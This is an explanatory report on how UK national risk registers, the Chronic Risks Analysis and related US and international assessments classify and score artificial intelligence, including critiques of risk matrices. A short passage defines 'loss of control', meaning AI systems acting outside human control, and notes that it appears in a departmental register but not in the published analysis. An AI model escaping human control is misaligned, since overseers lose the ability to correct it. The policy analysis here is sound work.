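# How national risk registers and government catastrophic-risk assessments treat artificial intelligence

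## What national risk registers, threat assessments and security strategies are

A national risk register is a published government list of the serious risks to a country, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Typical entries are floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks. Emergency planners use the list to decide what to prepare for. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008, and its 2026 edition contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

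Artificial intelligence was a late addition to these lists. Tech Monitor reported in *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) that AI first appeared in the British register that August, in a passage about misinformation and lost economic competitiveness. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" it. In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament on the day a new edition came out that the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. The government still classes AI itself as a long-term challenge, which it assesses separately, and tracks how AI changes the risks already on the list.

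### Documents with different jobs

Governments use risk registers to plan for emergencies. In the UK, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, compiles the National Risk Register (NRR) from assessments that those departments write. It is written for people who prepare for emergencies in the emergency services, infrastructure companies, charities and local councils. The Cabinet Office explained in *About the National Risk Register* that the 2023 edition was not for the general public. The published NRR is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which contains the government's full view of the most serious risks.

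An intelligence threat assessment is mostly about who might attack and by what means. Intelligence agencies write it for ministers, legislators and military commanders, and usually keep the detailed version secret. The best-known public example is the US Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released most recently on 18 March 2026. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), a secondary analysis, says it has more intelligence detail than the American strategy documents and, for the first time, a dedicated section on technological challenges. British agencies also issue single judgements of this type. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre told the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and named China as probably the best-equipped attacker, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Burnham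 to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Accidental damage by an AI system is harder to cover in such a document because there is no adversary behind it to monitor.

A national security strategy is a public statement of policy, signed by the head of government or a senior minister, that commits the government to priorities. The UK published its current strategy on 24 June 2025. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) summarises that strategy's outlook as one of geopolitical uncertainty, greater exposure to economic shocks and rapid technological change. Strategies tend to treat AI as an opportunity as well as a danger. The UK's 2023 strategy, the Integrated Review Refresh, counted AI among the national advantages that also make the country vulnerable, and the Cabinet Office repeated this point in *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

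Sometimes a legislature orders the assessment. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US executive branch to assess risks that could set back human civilisation worldwide. RAND, a research organisation, published the resulting study for the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. It covers six hazards, including AI. Congress is the first audience, and the executive cannot quietly drop a subject that the law names.

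Independent researchers write scientific assessments, even when governments commission them. Full editions of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, describes where experts disagree, and leaves policy to governments. Because the researchers aren't responsible for emergency planning, they can describe a possible harm without first deciding which ministry would respond.

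A government can devote a chapter of its security strategy to AI but give it no separate entry in its risk register without contradicting itself, because a register entry must describe an event that somebody could respond to. The lack of an entry is therefore weaker evidence of official indifference than it seems.

### Terms that recur

An acute risk is a discrete, time-limited event that calls for an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life over years. The two interact. Climate change, a chronic risk, makes acute risks such as floods and wildfires more frequent and severe.

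The UK scores each risk by its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the event after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. Planners do not treat this scenario as a forecast. Excluding extremes matters for AI in particular, because some of the outcomes that worry researchers most are extremes whose likelihood nobody can estimate with confidence.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Politicians now use the term without explanation. Cyprus Mail, for example, quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's prepared remarks that frontier models are advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

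Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain that control. The British government includes this risk in its assessments, but less visibly than in the national risk register. In a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, the security minister Dan Jarvis said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

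### How a risk reaches the British register

The Cabinet Office assigns each risk in the NSRA to a lead government department, usually the one that already makes policy in the area, so the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services. The lead can pass to another department during an emergency. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) listed the environment department as the lead for responding to a flood in England and the department for housing and communities as the lead for recovery. The list covers 46 types of emergency. AI is not one of them, although the heading for disruption to critical sectors includes cyber attacks and major software failures.

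Departments propose candidate risks after consulting experts inside and outside government. The Cabinet Office wants a range that represents the whole risk landscape rather than a complete list. It reasons that a plan for mass casualties or a long power cut will be useful whatever the cause. An older government method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), says a risk can be hard to assess because its description is so specific that parts of the assessment become impossible, or because there is too little evidence. Lack of evidence is a particular difficulty for AI, whose worst harms have no historical record.

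The owner then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which should be "challenging yet plausible" according to the same paper, and scores its likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, which is two years for malicious risks and five for all others. Impact covers seven dimensions, including deaths and damage to international relations.

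The pandemic entry shows that ranking a risk highly does not guarantee that a country prepares for the right scenario. Before Covid-19, planners had long ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they had built the scenario around influenza, and the government now concedes that it was less prepared than it should have been. Officials have since widened the scenario to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 action plan. The current version assumes an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population, and the government puts its likelihood at between 5 and 25 per cent.

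Eight standing panels of outside academic, technical and scientific specialists, each with an independent chair, review the risks in the draft before it enters the assessment. According to the description that accompanied the 2023 edition, reviewers fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and help to resolve inconsistent impact scores. The published method calls this role "challenge", and the department remains responsible for the assessment.

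The Cabinet Office brings the results together in the NSRA. The last full assessment before the 2023 register, which officials finished in autumn 2022, drew on 25,000 pieces of data. The government has since replaced these large periodic exercises with a rolling process and now updates the NSRA several times a year.

The last step is to publish the NRR, which has followed the structure of the classified assessment since 2023 under a policy that ministers describe as "transparent by default". Officials still withhold a few highly sensitive items and merge some others into groups. The published chart places each group at the average of its members' scores, so a reader cannot work out the score of a single risk inside it.

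The public version is also updated more slowly than the secret one. The government released one edition on 16 January 2025 (UK Government, *National Risk Register 2025*, 2025) and the next on 14 July 2026 (UK Government, *National Risk Register 2026*, 2026). Eighteen months is a long gap for AI. Even a new edition can contain old text. The short passage on AI's acute and chronic implications in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) repeats the 2023 wording exactly. The 2023 edition also described four examples of chronic risks, including AI. The 2025 edition replaced them with a list of 26, in which AI has one line.

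Since 2022 the NSRA has covered only acute risks, and the government assesses chronic ones separately, using a method that gives them no likelihood or impact scores. In July 2025 it published the results as the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), which covers 26 risks in seven themes, according to the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* page. The contents of the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* list AI under technology and cyber security, alongside cyber threats, digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. Whenever officials update the NSRA, each risk owner has to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the acute event that the owner is assessing.

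### What a listing leads to

When a risk is included in the NSRA, a department must plan for it. The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on the gravest risks, those that could affect the whole of society, as the UK Government confirmed in an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Officials also derive common planning assumptions from the assessment and send them, with the NSRA, to the devolved governments and local responders. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of its review of the NSRA method, departments and local bodies use the scenarios to write response plans and then build the capabilities those plans require. Many of these capabilities are generic. For example, teams that can deal with a contaminated site or many casualties are useful after both accidents and attacks.

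In England, 38 Local Resilience Forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, each produce a community risk register for their own area. The UK Government's guide gives examples of their priorities, including sea surges in Norfolk, wildfire in the Peak District and cyber security in Gloucestershire. None of the examples mentions AI. They are only illustrative, but they suggest that the national classification of AI as a chronic risk changes little for local planners.

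Listing a risk in the register does not automatically bring money or legislation. The published method has no step that turns a score into a budget or a bill; ministers make those decisions separately. Flood defence in England has £4.2 billion over three years because the government set up an investment programme for it. Ministers announced tighter rules on political donations the week before officials added interference in the democratic process to the register in July 2026. A listing can strengthen a department's case for funds or powers, which is one reason people argue over what belongs on the register. An entry for AI would give the risk an owner, a scenario and a set of plans, but would not by itself change how AI companies are regulated.

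### Official assessments that mention AI, 2023–2026

| Date | Document | Issued by | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | National Risk Register, 2023 edition | Cabinet Office | First appearance in the register, in the text on chronic risks and without a score |
| October 2024 | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment | RAND, for the US Department of Homeland Security | One of six hazards |
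| January 2025 | National Risk Register, 2025 edition | UK Government | One of 26 listed drivers of chronic risk |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | Independent experts, for a group of governments | Sole subject |
| June 2025 | National Security Strategy | UK Government | Part of the account of rapid technological change |
| July 2025 | Chronic Risks Analysis | UK Government | One of 26 chronic risks |
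| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Independent experts, for a group of governments | Sole subject |
| March 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | US Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Covered in the first dedicated section on technological challenges |
| July 2026 | National Risk Register, 2026 edition | UK Government | A chronic risk, monitored for its effect on listed risks such as cyber attacks |
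| July 2026 | Resilience Action Plan, implementation report | Cabinet Office | A longer-term challenge to the economy, jobs and social trust |

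## How risks are scored, and where AI stands beside pandemics, nuclear conflict and power failure

The UK risk matrix is a grid of 25 cells. Assessors score each acute risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and the two scores determine its cell. AI and climate change are not on the matrix because the government classes both as chronic risks. How serious this omission is depends on how much planners can learn from the placement of other risks, which is a good deal for floods but rather little for the most extreme events.

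### The two scales

The UK Government published the thresholds below in the 2023 edition of the register. The likelihood bands and the names of the impact levels are the same in 2026. The two scales are independent, so a risk that scores 4 for likelihood can have any impact score.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
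| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales rise in multiples. From the second likelihood band upwards, each band starts at five times the starting point of the one below. The upper limits for deaths also rise fivefold from one band to the next, and the cost bands rise tenfold. Officials need steps this large to show a rail accident and a pandemic on one chart. The highest likelihood band starts at only 25 per cent because all the risks in the assessment are fairly improbable.

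Departments estimate the five-year likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. Assessors estimate the two-year likelihood of attacks by weighing the attacker's intention against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. They express the result on the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, a standard scale that matches phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability.

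The yardstick is coarse at the lower end. Its phrase "remote chance" covers 0 to 5 per cent, a range that spans three of the matrix's five bands. An analyst who has concluded only that an attack is a remote chance must then choose a score from 1, which means less than one chance in 500, to 3, which can mean one in 20.

Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order. Assessors score each from 0 to 5 by the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the results. According to the UK Government guide to the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a risk can reach the top level without killing many people. The Royal Academy of Engineering reprinted the fuller list of indicators from the 2020 edition, where signs of a top-level event included the evacuation of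 100,000 people over three days, the loss of health and care services for 40 per cent of the population for 30 days, and a national loss of electricity of any length.

Assessors mainly count harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. They also rate their confidence in each score, taking into account the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The 2023 edition showed this uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point on each risk's own page, but left the lines out of the summary matrix.

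### The 2026 cells

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic | 5–25% |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | Catastrophic | 5–25% |
| National power outage | Catastrophic | Under 5% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, gravest of three entries | Catastrophic | Under 5% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies | Significant | 1–5% |
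| High temperatures and heatwave | Significant | 1–5% |
| Flooding (coastal, river and surface water) | Significant | 1–5% |
| Cyber attacks | Moderate | 5–25% |
| Climate change | No cell | No cell |
| Artificial intelligence | No cell | No cell |

No published risk combines a catastrophic impact with a higher likelihood than a pandemic or a water failure.

In 2023 the water entry was in the bottom row of the matrix, as a minor risk. Officials have since raised its impact to catastrophic. The UK Government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. The infrastructure can hardly have changed that much in three years, so most of the change in the score must come from the assessment. If assessors can be this wrong about water infrastructure, a score for a technology that changes every few months, as AI does,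 would deserve even less trust.

A national power outage is less likely but could cause a rapid "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. For the 2026 edition, assessors used lessons from the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025.

Nuclear miscalculation is in the same cell of the matrix as a heatwave because of how the register defines it. The UK government's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes a state that wrongly believes an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike. The entry excludes any exchange that involves the UK or its allies, and assessors score mainly the harm that reaches Britain. Officials have a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the country, according to the UK government's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, and they keep even the conventional attack's position on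 the matrix secret. Using the public register to compare AI with nuclear conflict therefore means comparing it with the effects on Britain of a war between other countries.

A moderate overall score for cyber attacks can also cover much more severe scenarios. Some of the cyber scenarios that officials added in 2026 could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, although the general cyber entry is only moderate. In 2023 officials grouped cyber attacks on infrastructure together and plotted the group's average. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*, which covered an earlier edition, reported that assessors rated cyber attacks moderate overall but gave a catastrophic rating to an attack that brought down the entire electricity transmission system.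 If AI made only that worst attack more likely, the average would barely change.

The matrix has no entry for climate change itself, but its entries for heat and flooding cover much of the near-term harm. AI has no comparable set of entries. It can raise the score of an existing risk, such as a cyber attack, but officials would have no entry for a new kind of emergency caused by AI systems.

### The limit at the top of the impact scale

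An accident in the UK that killed 1,001 people would pass the register's threshold for deaths and score 5. In the register's pandemic scenario, up to half of the UK's roughly 69 million people fall ill, or about 34.5 million. If 1% of those cases were fatal, 345,000 people would die. The pandemic would also score 5, although it would kill about 345 times as many people as the accident.

If the scale continued in fivefold steps, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths and level 6 at 25,000. The pandemic would be at level 8, and an event that killed everyone in the country would be at level 11. The matrix gives all these events the same score, so nobody can use it to rank them.

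The ceiling is defensible for emergency planning, because a council that cannot manage alone after 1,000 deaths would also need help after 345,000. The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool, and planners can take the top level to mean that local services will not cope alone. UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning to Read Risks* (2023), which the Cabinet Office commissioned, defines catastrophic risks partly as those that would need coordination and support from central government.

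A minister with money to prevent only one of two catastrophic risks, however, needs to know how much worse one is than the other, and cannot tell this from two scores of 5. Assessors would give a 5 to an AI-related disaster that killed 2,000 people, and they could give no higher score to one that threatened human survival. In practice they would probably exclude the second as too extreme for a reasonable worst-case scenario.

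### Cox's case against risk matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of grids that sort risks by frequency and severity. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than one in ten. They put very different risks in the same category and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

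The UK's bands can produce that last error. A risk with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people has 49 expected deaths, and one with a 5.1 per cent chance of killing 201 has about 10. Both fall in the "significant" impact band, but the second is in a higher likelihood band, so it looks worse on the matrix even though its expected deaths are about a fifth of the first's.

The published cells give no reason to rank nuclear miscalculation above or below cyber attacks. If deaths alone decided the scores, the same calculation would give between 2 and 50 expected deaths both for a risk with a significant impact and a likelihood of 1–5 per cent and for one with a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25 per cent.

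Cox also found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than random choice when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. National risks often follow this pattern. For example, the three CBRN entries of 2026 are rated catastrophic, significant and limited in impact, and the limited one has the highest likelihood.

He set out conditions under which a well-designed matrix can at least separate its highest-rated risks from its lowest-rated. The UK matrix goes some way towards this because each step on its scales is a multiple of the one below. Across most of the grid, if one risk's two scores add up to at least two points more than another's, its expected deaths cannot be lower.

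The guarantee fails at two edges of the grid, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit and the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. A very rare and very extreme risk belongs in the corner where these edges meet. Its likelihood could be anything below 0.2 per cent and its death toll anything from 1,001 to the whole population, so expected deaths could be close to zero or as high as 138,000. Many of the AI outcomes that people most want governments to assess would fall in this corner if assessors scored them.

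The government has kept the matrix. It reports likelihood and impact separately instead of multiplying them, which avoids some of the false precision that Cox criticized. Yet its guide also uses the two scores together to list the "most significant" risks, and readers will naturally treat the upper right of the grid as a ranking.

### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method behind the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment. The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations that produced or used the assessment, and studied how companies and public bodies handle risk. Some of those it consulted likened the assessment to "comparing apples and oranges".

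The reviewers found that confidence in the likelihood scores varied greatly. Assessors can be fairly sure about floods, which happen often enough to leave a record. They have much less evidence about malicious attacks, where conditions change fast, and about events that have never occurred.

The Academy's other main concern was the use of a single scenario to score a risk. A risk can take many forms that need different responses, and a score for one form can understate the total risk. If a type of emergency could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 per cent. A department that scores only one of them will put the risk a band too low. This problem applies to AI because the harms people attribute to it range from fraud to weapons development, and assessors can learn little about one harm from a scenario for another.

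The Academy made 13 recommendations. The government acted on several before the 2023 edition:

- It separated chronic risks from acute ones. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* credits this change to the Academy and names AI and climate change among the risks that moved. AI therefore arrived in the register, in 2023, already outside the scoring system.
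- It allowed several scenarios for one risk where the impacts or the planning would differ, as the UK Resilience Lessons Digest reported.
- It lengthened the assessment period for non-malicious risks and moved to rolling updates.

The government has not adopted the most radical proposal for the register, the Academy's suggestion to replace likelihood with preparedness. The matrix would then plot how bad an event would be against how ready the country is for it. Assessors would start with a range of scenarios, identify their consequences, and ask what measures exist to prevent, limit, respond to and recover from them, and who is responsible for each measure. A risk would move across the matrix as preparations improved or worsened. The Academy tried the idea in a workshop on flood risk and recommended piloting it on several variations of one risk.

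This approach is appealing for risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate. An official may have no idea how probable a serious AI accident is, but can find out whether any department has a plan for one. The Academy acknowledged that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards and for risks where the country cannot expand its response quickly. It also warned against taking money away from a likely risk merely because the country had prepared well for it.

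Preparedness is also hard to score. As a possible model, the Academy pointed to the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease. The 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world and the United Kingdom second, but when Covid-19 reached them a few months later, neither coped as well as its rank implied. An AI preparedness score could be misleading in the same way, since officials would be grading plans that no emergency had tested.

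### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the influenza scenario

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the report of its first module, on resilience and preparedness, in July 2024. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza. They had also concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dying people and thought too little about stopping the disease from spreading.

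In the 2023 edition, the UK Government explained that any new respiratory disease would probably resemble influenza in spreading quickly between people at close quarters and having few easy countermeasures at the start. Officials therefore assumed that a plan for influenza would work for most other respiratory diseases.

The mistake was basing a general plan on one scenario. The 2020 matrix, which the Academy also reprinted, put pandemics at the top impact level and outbreaks of high consequence infectious disease two levels lower. Planners associated coronaviruses such as SARS with the smaller kind of outbreak. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus but spread on the scale of pandemic influenza, so neither entry described it well.

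The pandemic's score was correct throughout, so better arithmetic would not have helped. In that respect, the Inquiry's criticism is more troubling than Cox's. A department could put AI in the right cell and still plan for the wrong event. For example, it might prepare for a large AI-assisted cyber attack and then face a failure in systems that hospitals and banks had come to depend on.

Hallett recommended that the UK and devolved governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and instead assess a wider range, study how risks combine, and consider long-term risks together with short-term ones. Progress is modest outside the pandemic entry. The 2026 edition has only eight linked scenarios, so the large majority of risks still have one published scenario each.

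### Risks with no historical record

Of these criticisms, the Academy's point about likelihood applies most directly to AI. Assessors can count past events for natural hazards and study potential attackers for deliberate attacks, which would work to some extent for criminals or states that use AI. For a severe accident with an advanced AI system, they have neither a record of similar disasters nor an adversary to watch. If expert estimates ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent, they would span four of the five likelihood bands, and a single plotted point would hide that range.

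The ceiling on impact matters more for AI than for most risks, but only to readers who want the register to guide prevention. For emergency planners, the reliance on single scenarios is probably the greater problem, because a scenario can lead them to buy the wrong equipment or train the wrong people. They can work without a precise probability, since many of their capabilities are useful in many kinds of emergency.

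The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended ways to look beyond past events, including analysing near misses and "red teaming", in which a group attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. Assessors can also use evidence from other countries, but this is less useful than usual for AI because no country has yet had a national AI emergency of the gravest kind that researchers describe.

Even so, the government has scored events with no direct precedent. No state has launched a nuclear strike because it misread another's intentions. Britain has never lost its whole electricity grid, and the pathogen in the pandemic scenario is unknown by definition. Assessors had related evidence in each case, such as Cold War false alarms, the Iberian blackout and earlier pandemics, and they accepted a good deal of uncertainty. The lack of a historical record would make any score for AI less reliable, but it doesn't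 fully explain why AI has no score.

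## Why the UK classes AI as a chronic risk

AI has no score because officials class it as a chronic risk, and they don't score chronic risks. They have published little argument for classing it this way. The 2023 and 2025 registers define chronic risks in general terms and count AI among them, and the CRA adds only that rapid advances in AI pose "enduring challenges". Readers have to infer the reasons from those definitions and from how officials treat other chronic risks.

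### The wording from 2023 to 2026

Over three years, officials wrote more about AI and linked it more closely to the scored risks, but they kept it in the chronic category.

The 2020 register had entries for chronic risks, but officials had removed them by August 2023, when AI first appeared in the register. In that edition, the UK Government called AI "another risk being examined", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". The government's two examples, misinformation and lost competitiveness, are not emergencies. A separate box on AI followed boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance (the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive treatment) and organised crime. The introduction described all four as chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", although AI was new to it.

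The other three boxes contained measurements: 1.2°C of warming, 7,600 British deaths a year from resistant infections, and an annual cost of at least £37 billion from organised crime. The AI box had no figures and almost nothing about what might go wrong. It mostly described policy, including a forthcoming summit on AI safety and a promised central function to monitor AI risks.

The category confused some people from the start. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* turned the official text into a warning of "chronically harmful misinformation". James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, took the distinction seriously. IBTimes' *UK government launches National Risk Register to bolster energy security and resilience* reports that he stressed the need to identify and address chronic risks, including those from AI.

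In January 2025 the UK Government kept the register's sentence about chronic and acute risks but removed the boxes. It listed "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" in a table of "drivers of chronic risk". Officials have called the items on this list both drivers and risks, although a driver acts on other risks and a risk can do harm by itself. The minister's foreword mentioned AI in 2023 but not in 2025. Officials kept the analysis behind the table, the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), classified until July 2025.

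The UK Government guide to the July 2026 edition lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It doesn't repeat the phrase about spanning both categories, which Jarvis had also left out in February 2026 when he told Parliament that the 2025 edition referred to AI "as a chronic risk". Defence Online (2026) reports that officials added seven acute risks in 2026, and links the update to AI's effect on the sophistication and spread of cyber attacks. The additions include attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems, but no emergency that an AI system causes by itself.

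### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

In the CRA's four-page entry on AI, the UK Government defines AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and solving problems. It states that the assessment focuses on frontier AI, but much of the entry is about AI in general. The evidence section covers biased training data, privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, energy use and the loss of income tax if machines replace workers. These are real problems, but most would exist even if nobody built another frontier model.

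According to the entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, an eight- to 16-fold increase each year. Officials took the figure from a 2023 review. They illustrated AI's abilities with examples such as generating content, passing exams and making images from text prompts, which were already dated when the entry came out in July 2025.

Officials list three vulnerabilities. Biased data could make AI particularly harmful to groups who already face discrimination, and automation threatens repetitive jobs in fields such as finance and insurance. The third, and the only one that could produce an emergency, is that progress in AI may bring new attackers into cyber crime.

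The CRA lists three mitigations for AI: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced systems and advises governments; the NHS AI Lab, which brought health services and technology companies together; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024. These bodies do research, testing or coordination, and none would take charge if an AI system caused a serious accident. Officials caution that the mitigations throughout the CRA are examples and may not reflect current policy.

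In the short term, officials expect AI-enabled disinformation to increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost jobs. They also expect easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, to help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on misuse. They leave open how capable AI might become, although this would affect everything else they list.

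A diagram at the end links AI to seven other risks, five of them chronic. The two acute ones are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with a note that frontier AI may help someone design a bioweapon. Both involve a person using AI to attack others, and the diagram doesn't link AI to any accident.

Loss of control does not appear in the entry, its diagram or the cross-cutting analysis at the end of the CRA. The closest mention is in the definition, which says that AI's advance could outpace safety measures. But the published text may not match the classified one. Officials list 26 chronic risks but publish only 25 assessments, because they are still reviewing the one on end-to-end encryption. The omission therefore shows what officials chose to tell the public, but is weaker evidence of what they have considered.

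### How officials assess a risk without scoring it

The Cabinet Office developed the method with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. They chose the risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. For each risk, staff reviewed the literature and asked academics and other departments to challenge their findings. They then considered how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed. Finally, they mapped impacts to identify which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

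The Chronic Risks Analysis includes instructions, based on the government's Futures Toolkit, for organisations that want to explore how chronic risks could combine. A group picks several risks, writes a short scenario in which they combine, and traces the consequences over two to three years, then three to five, then five to 20. One official example combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, with criminals using AI-designed ransomware against firms that can't hire enough people to defend themselves. The group keeps the scenario it can learn the most from, without estimating how likely it is.

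The instructions tell participants not to reject anything as too improbable, but also to steer the discussion back if it becomes too utopian or dystopian. This is sensible advice for most subjects, but for AI it could push a group away from the severe outcomes that worry many researchers. Officials wrote the instructions for users, and may have explored those outcomes further in their own workshops.

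The UK government defends the lack of scores in one sentence, saying that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes probabilistic assessment "less effective". The point about endurance is sound, because a likelihood score measures the chance that something will happen. A condition that already exists, such as a warming climate or the widespread use of AI, would score 100 per cent, which doesn't help planners. "Systemic" presumably refers to harm that spreads through other risks. If assessors scored climate change as a whole, they would count deaths from heat and floods that they had already counted under other risks.

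This reasoning rules out a single score for AI, but not probabilities for specific developments, such as a given level of unemployment in one industry by 2030 or an AI-related accident that kills more than 200 people. Officials claim only that such methods are less effective for chronic risks, so they could still use them in part.

In the mapping, state threats have the most direct connections of any chronic risk, including effects on 11 acute risks. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. Officials do not name AI among the most connected risks, which is surprising for a general-purpose technology. This may be because the count of direct links depends on how officials divide risks into categories. If AI helps criminals write malicious software, for example, some of its effect on hospitals and banks would count as a link from cyber security.

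### What the label changes in practice

Severe space weather, unlike AI, gives planners a specific scenario to prepare for. Solar activity is constant and mostly causes no noticeable disruption, but a severe event could disrupt air travel for weeks and cut power in parts of the UK. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, notes that the risk has been on the register since 2011 and that in 2025 the government put its likelihood at 5–25 per cent over five years. Planners can ask which flights, substations and satellites would fail in such an event.

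A scored risk in the register comes with a worst-case scenario and a list of the capabilities that responders may need, but officials have published neither for AI. Hospitals and councils can therefore use the CRA to think about AI, but not to decide how many staff or how much equipment an AI emergency would require.

The chronic label reflects how officials assess a risk and who responds to it, so a missing score does not mean that they think the risk is small. Like AI, antimicrobial resistance has no score, even though resistant infections cause 7,600 deaths a year, more than seven times the threshold for a catastrophic acute risk.

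### The rule for owners of acute risks

AI can still affect the scores indirectly, because risk owners must show how chronic risks contribute to acute events. The UK Government guide to the 2026 edition says that they "must also evidence" this, which requires a written record. That is firmer than the government's account of the previous year. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, said that reviewing the register included "considering" longer-term risks and trends, which officials can do without recording anything about AI.

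The rule clearly fits the method for assessing cyber attacks, because assessors already consider the attacker's capability, which AI can increase. According to the guide, AI can automate attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to launch them.

Risk owners will find the rule easier to follow for climate change than for AI. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that the number could rise by about 27 per cent, to 8 million, by 2050. The owner of a flood risk can work from that estimate. The guide describes how AI would change cyber attacks but gives no comparable number.

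Even a large effect from AI may not show in the published register. The likelihood band for cyber attacks runs from 5 to 25 per cent, so AI could raise the chance of an attack from 6 to 24 per cent without changing the score. Each owner also considers only how AI affects a single risk. One may find that AI makes cyber attacks somewhat worse, and another the same for biological attacks, but the published method has no step for combining their findings. An emergency with no entry in the register has no owner to provide the evidence.

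### Whether AI should also have an acute entry

The chronic risk label fits most of what officials write about AI. The technology's general use is ongoing rather than a single event, as are harms such as biased decisions or a shrinking tax base. Ministers deal with these harms through laws, regulators and training schemes rather than emergency services, and officials define chronic risks partly by this kind of response.

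Existing entries also cover many of the sudden harms. A hospital that loses its computers to ransomware needs the same help whether a person or an AI system wrote the code, and a separate AI entry would count the same attack twice. The UK Government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. That supported classing AI as a chronic risk when it first entered the register. But the forecast only ran to 2025, so it can't settle how to class the systems of 2026.

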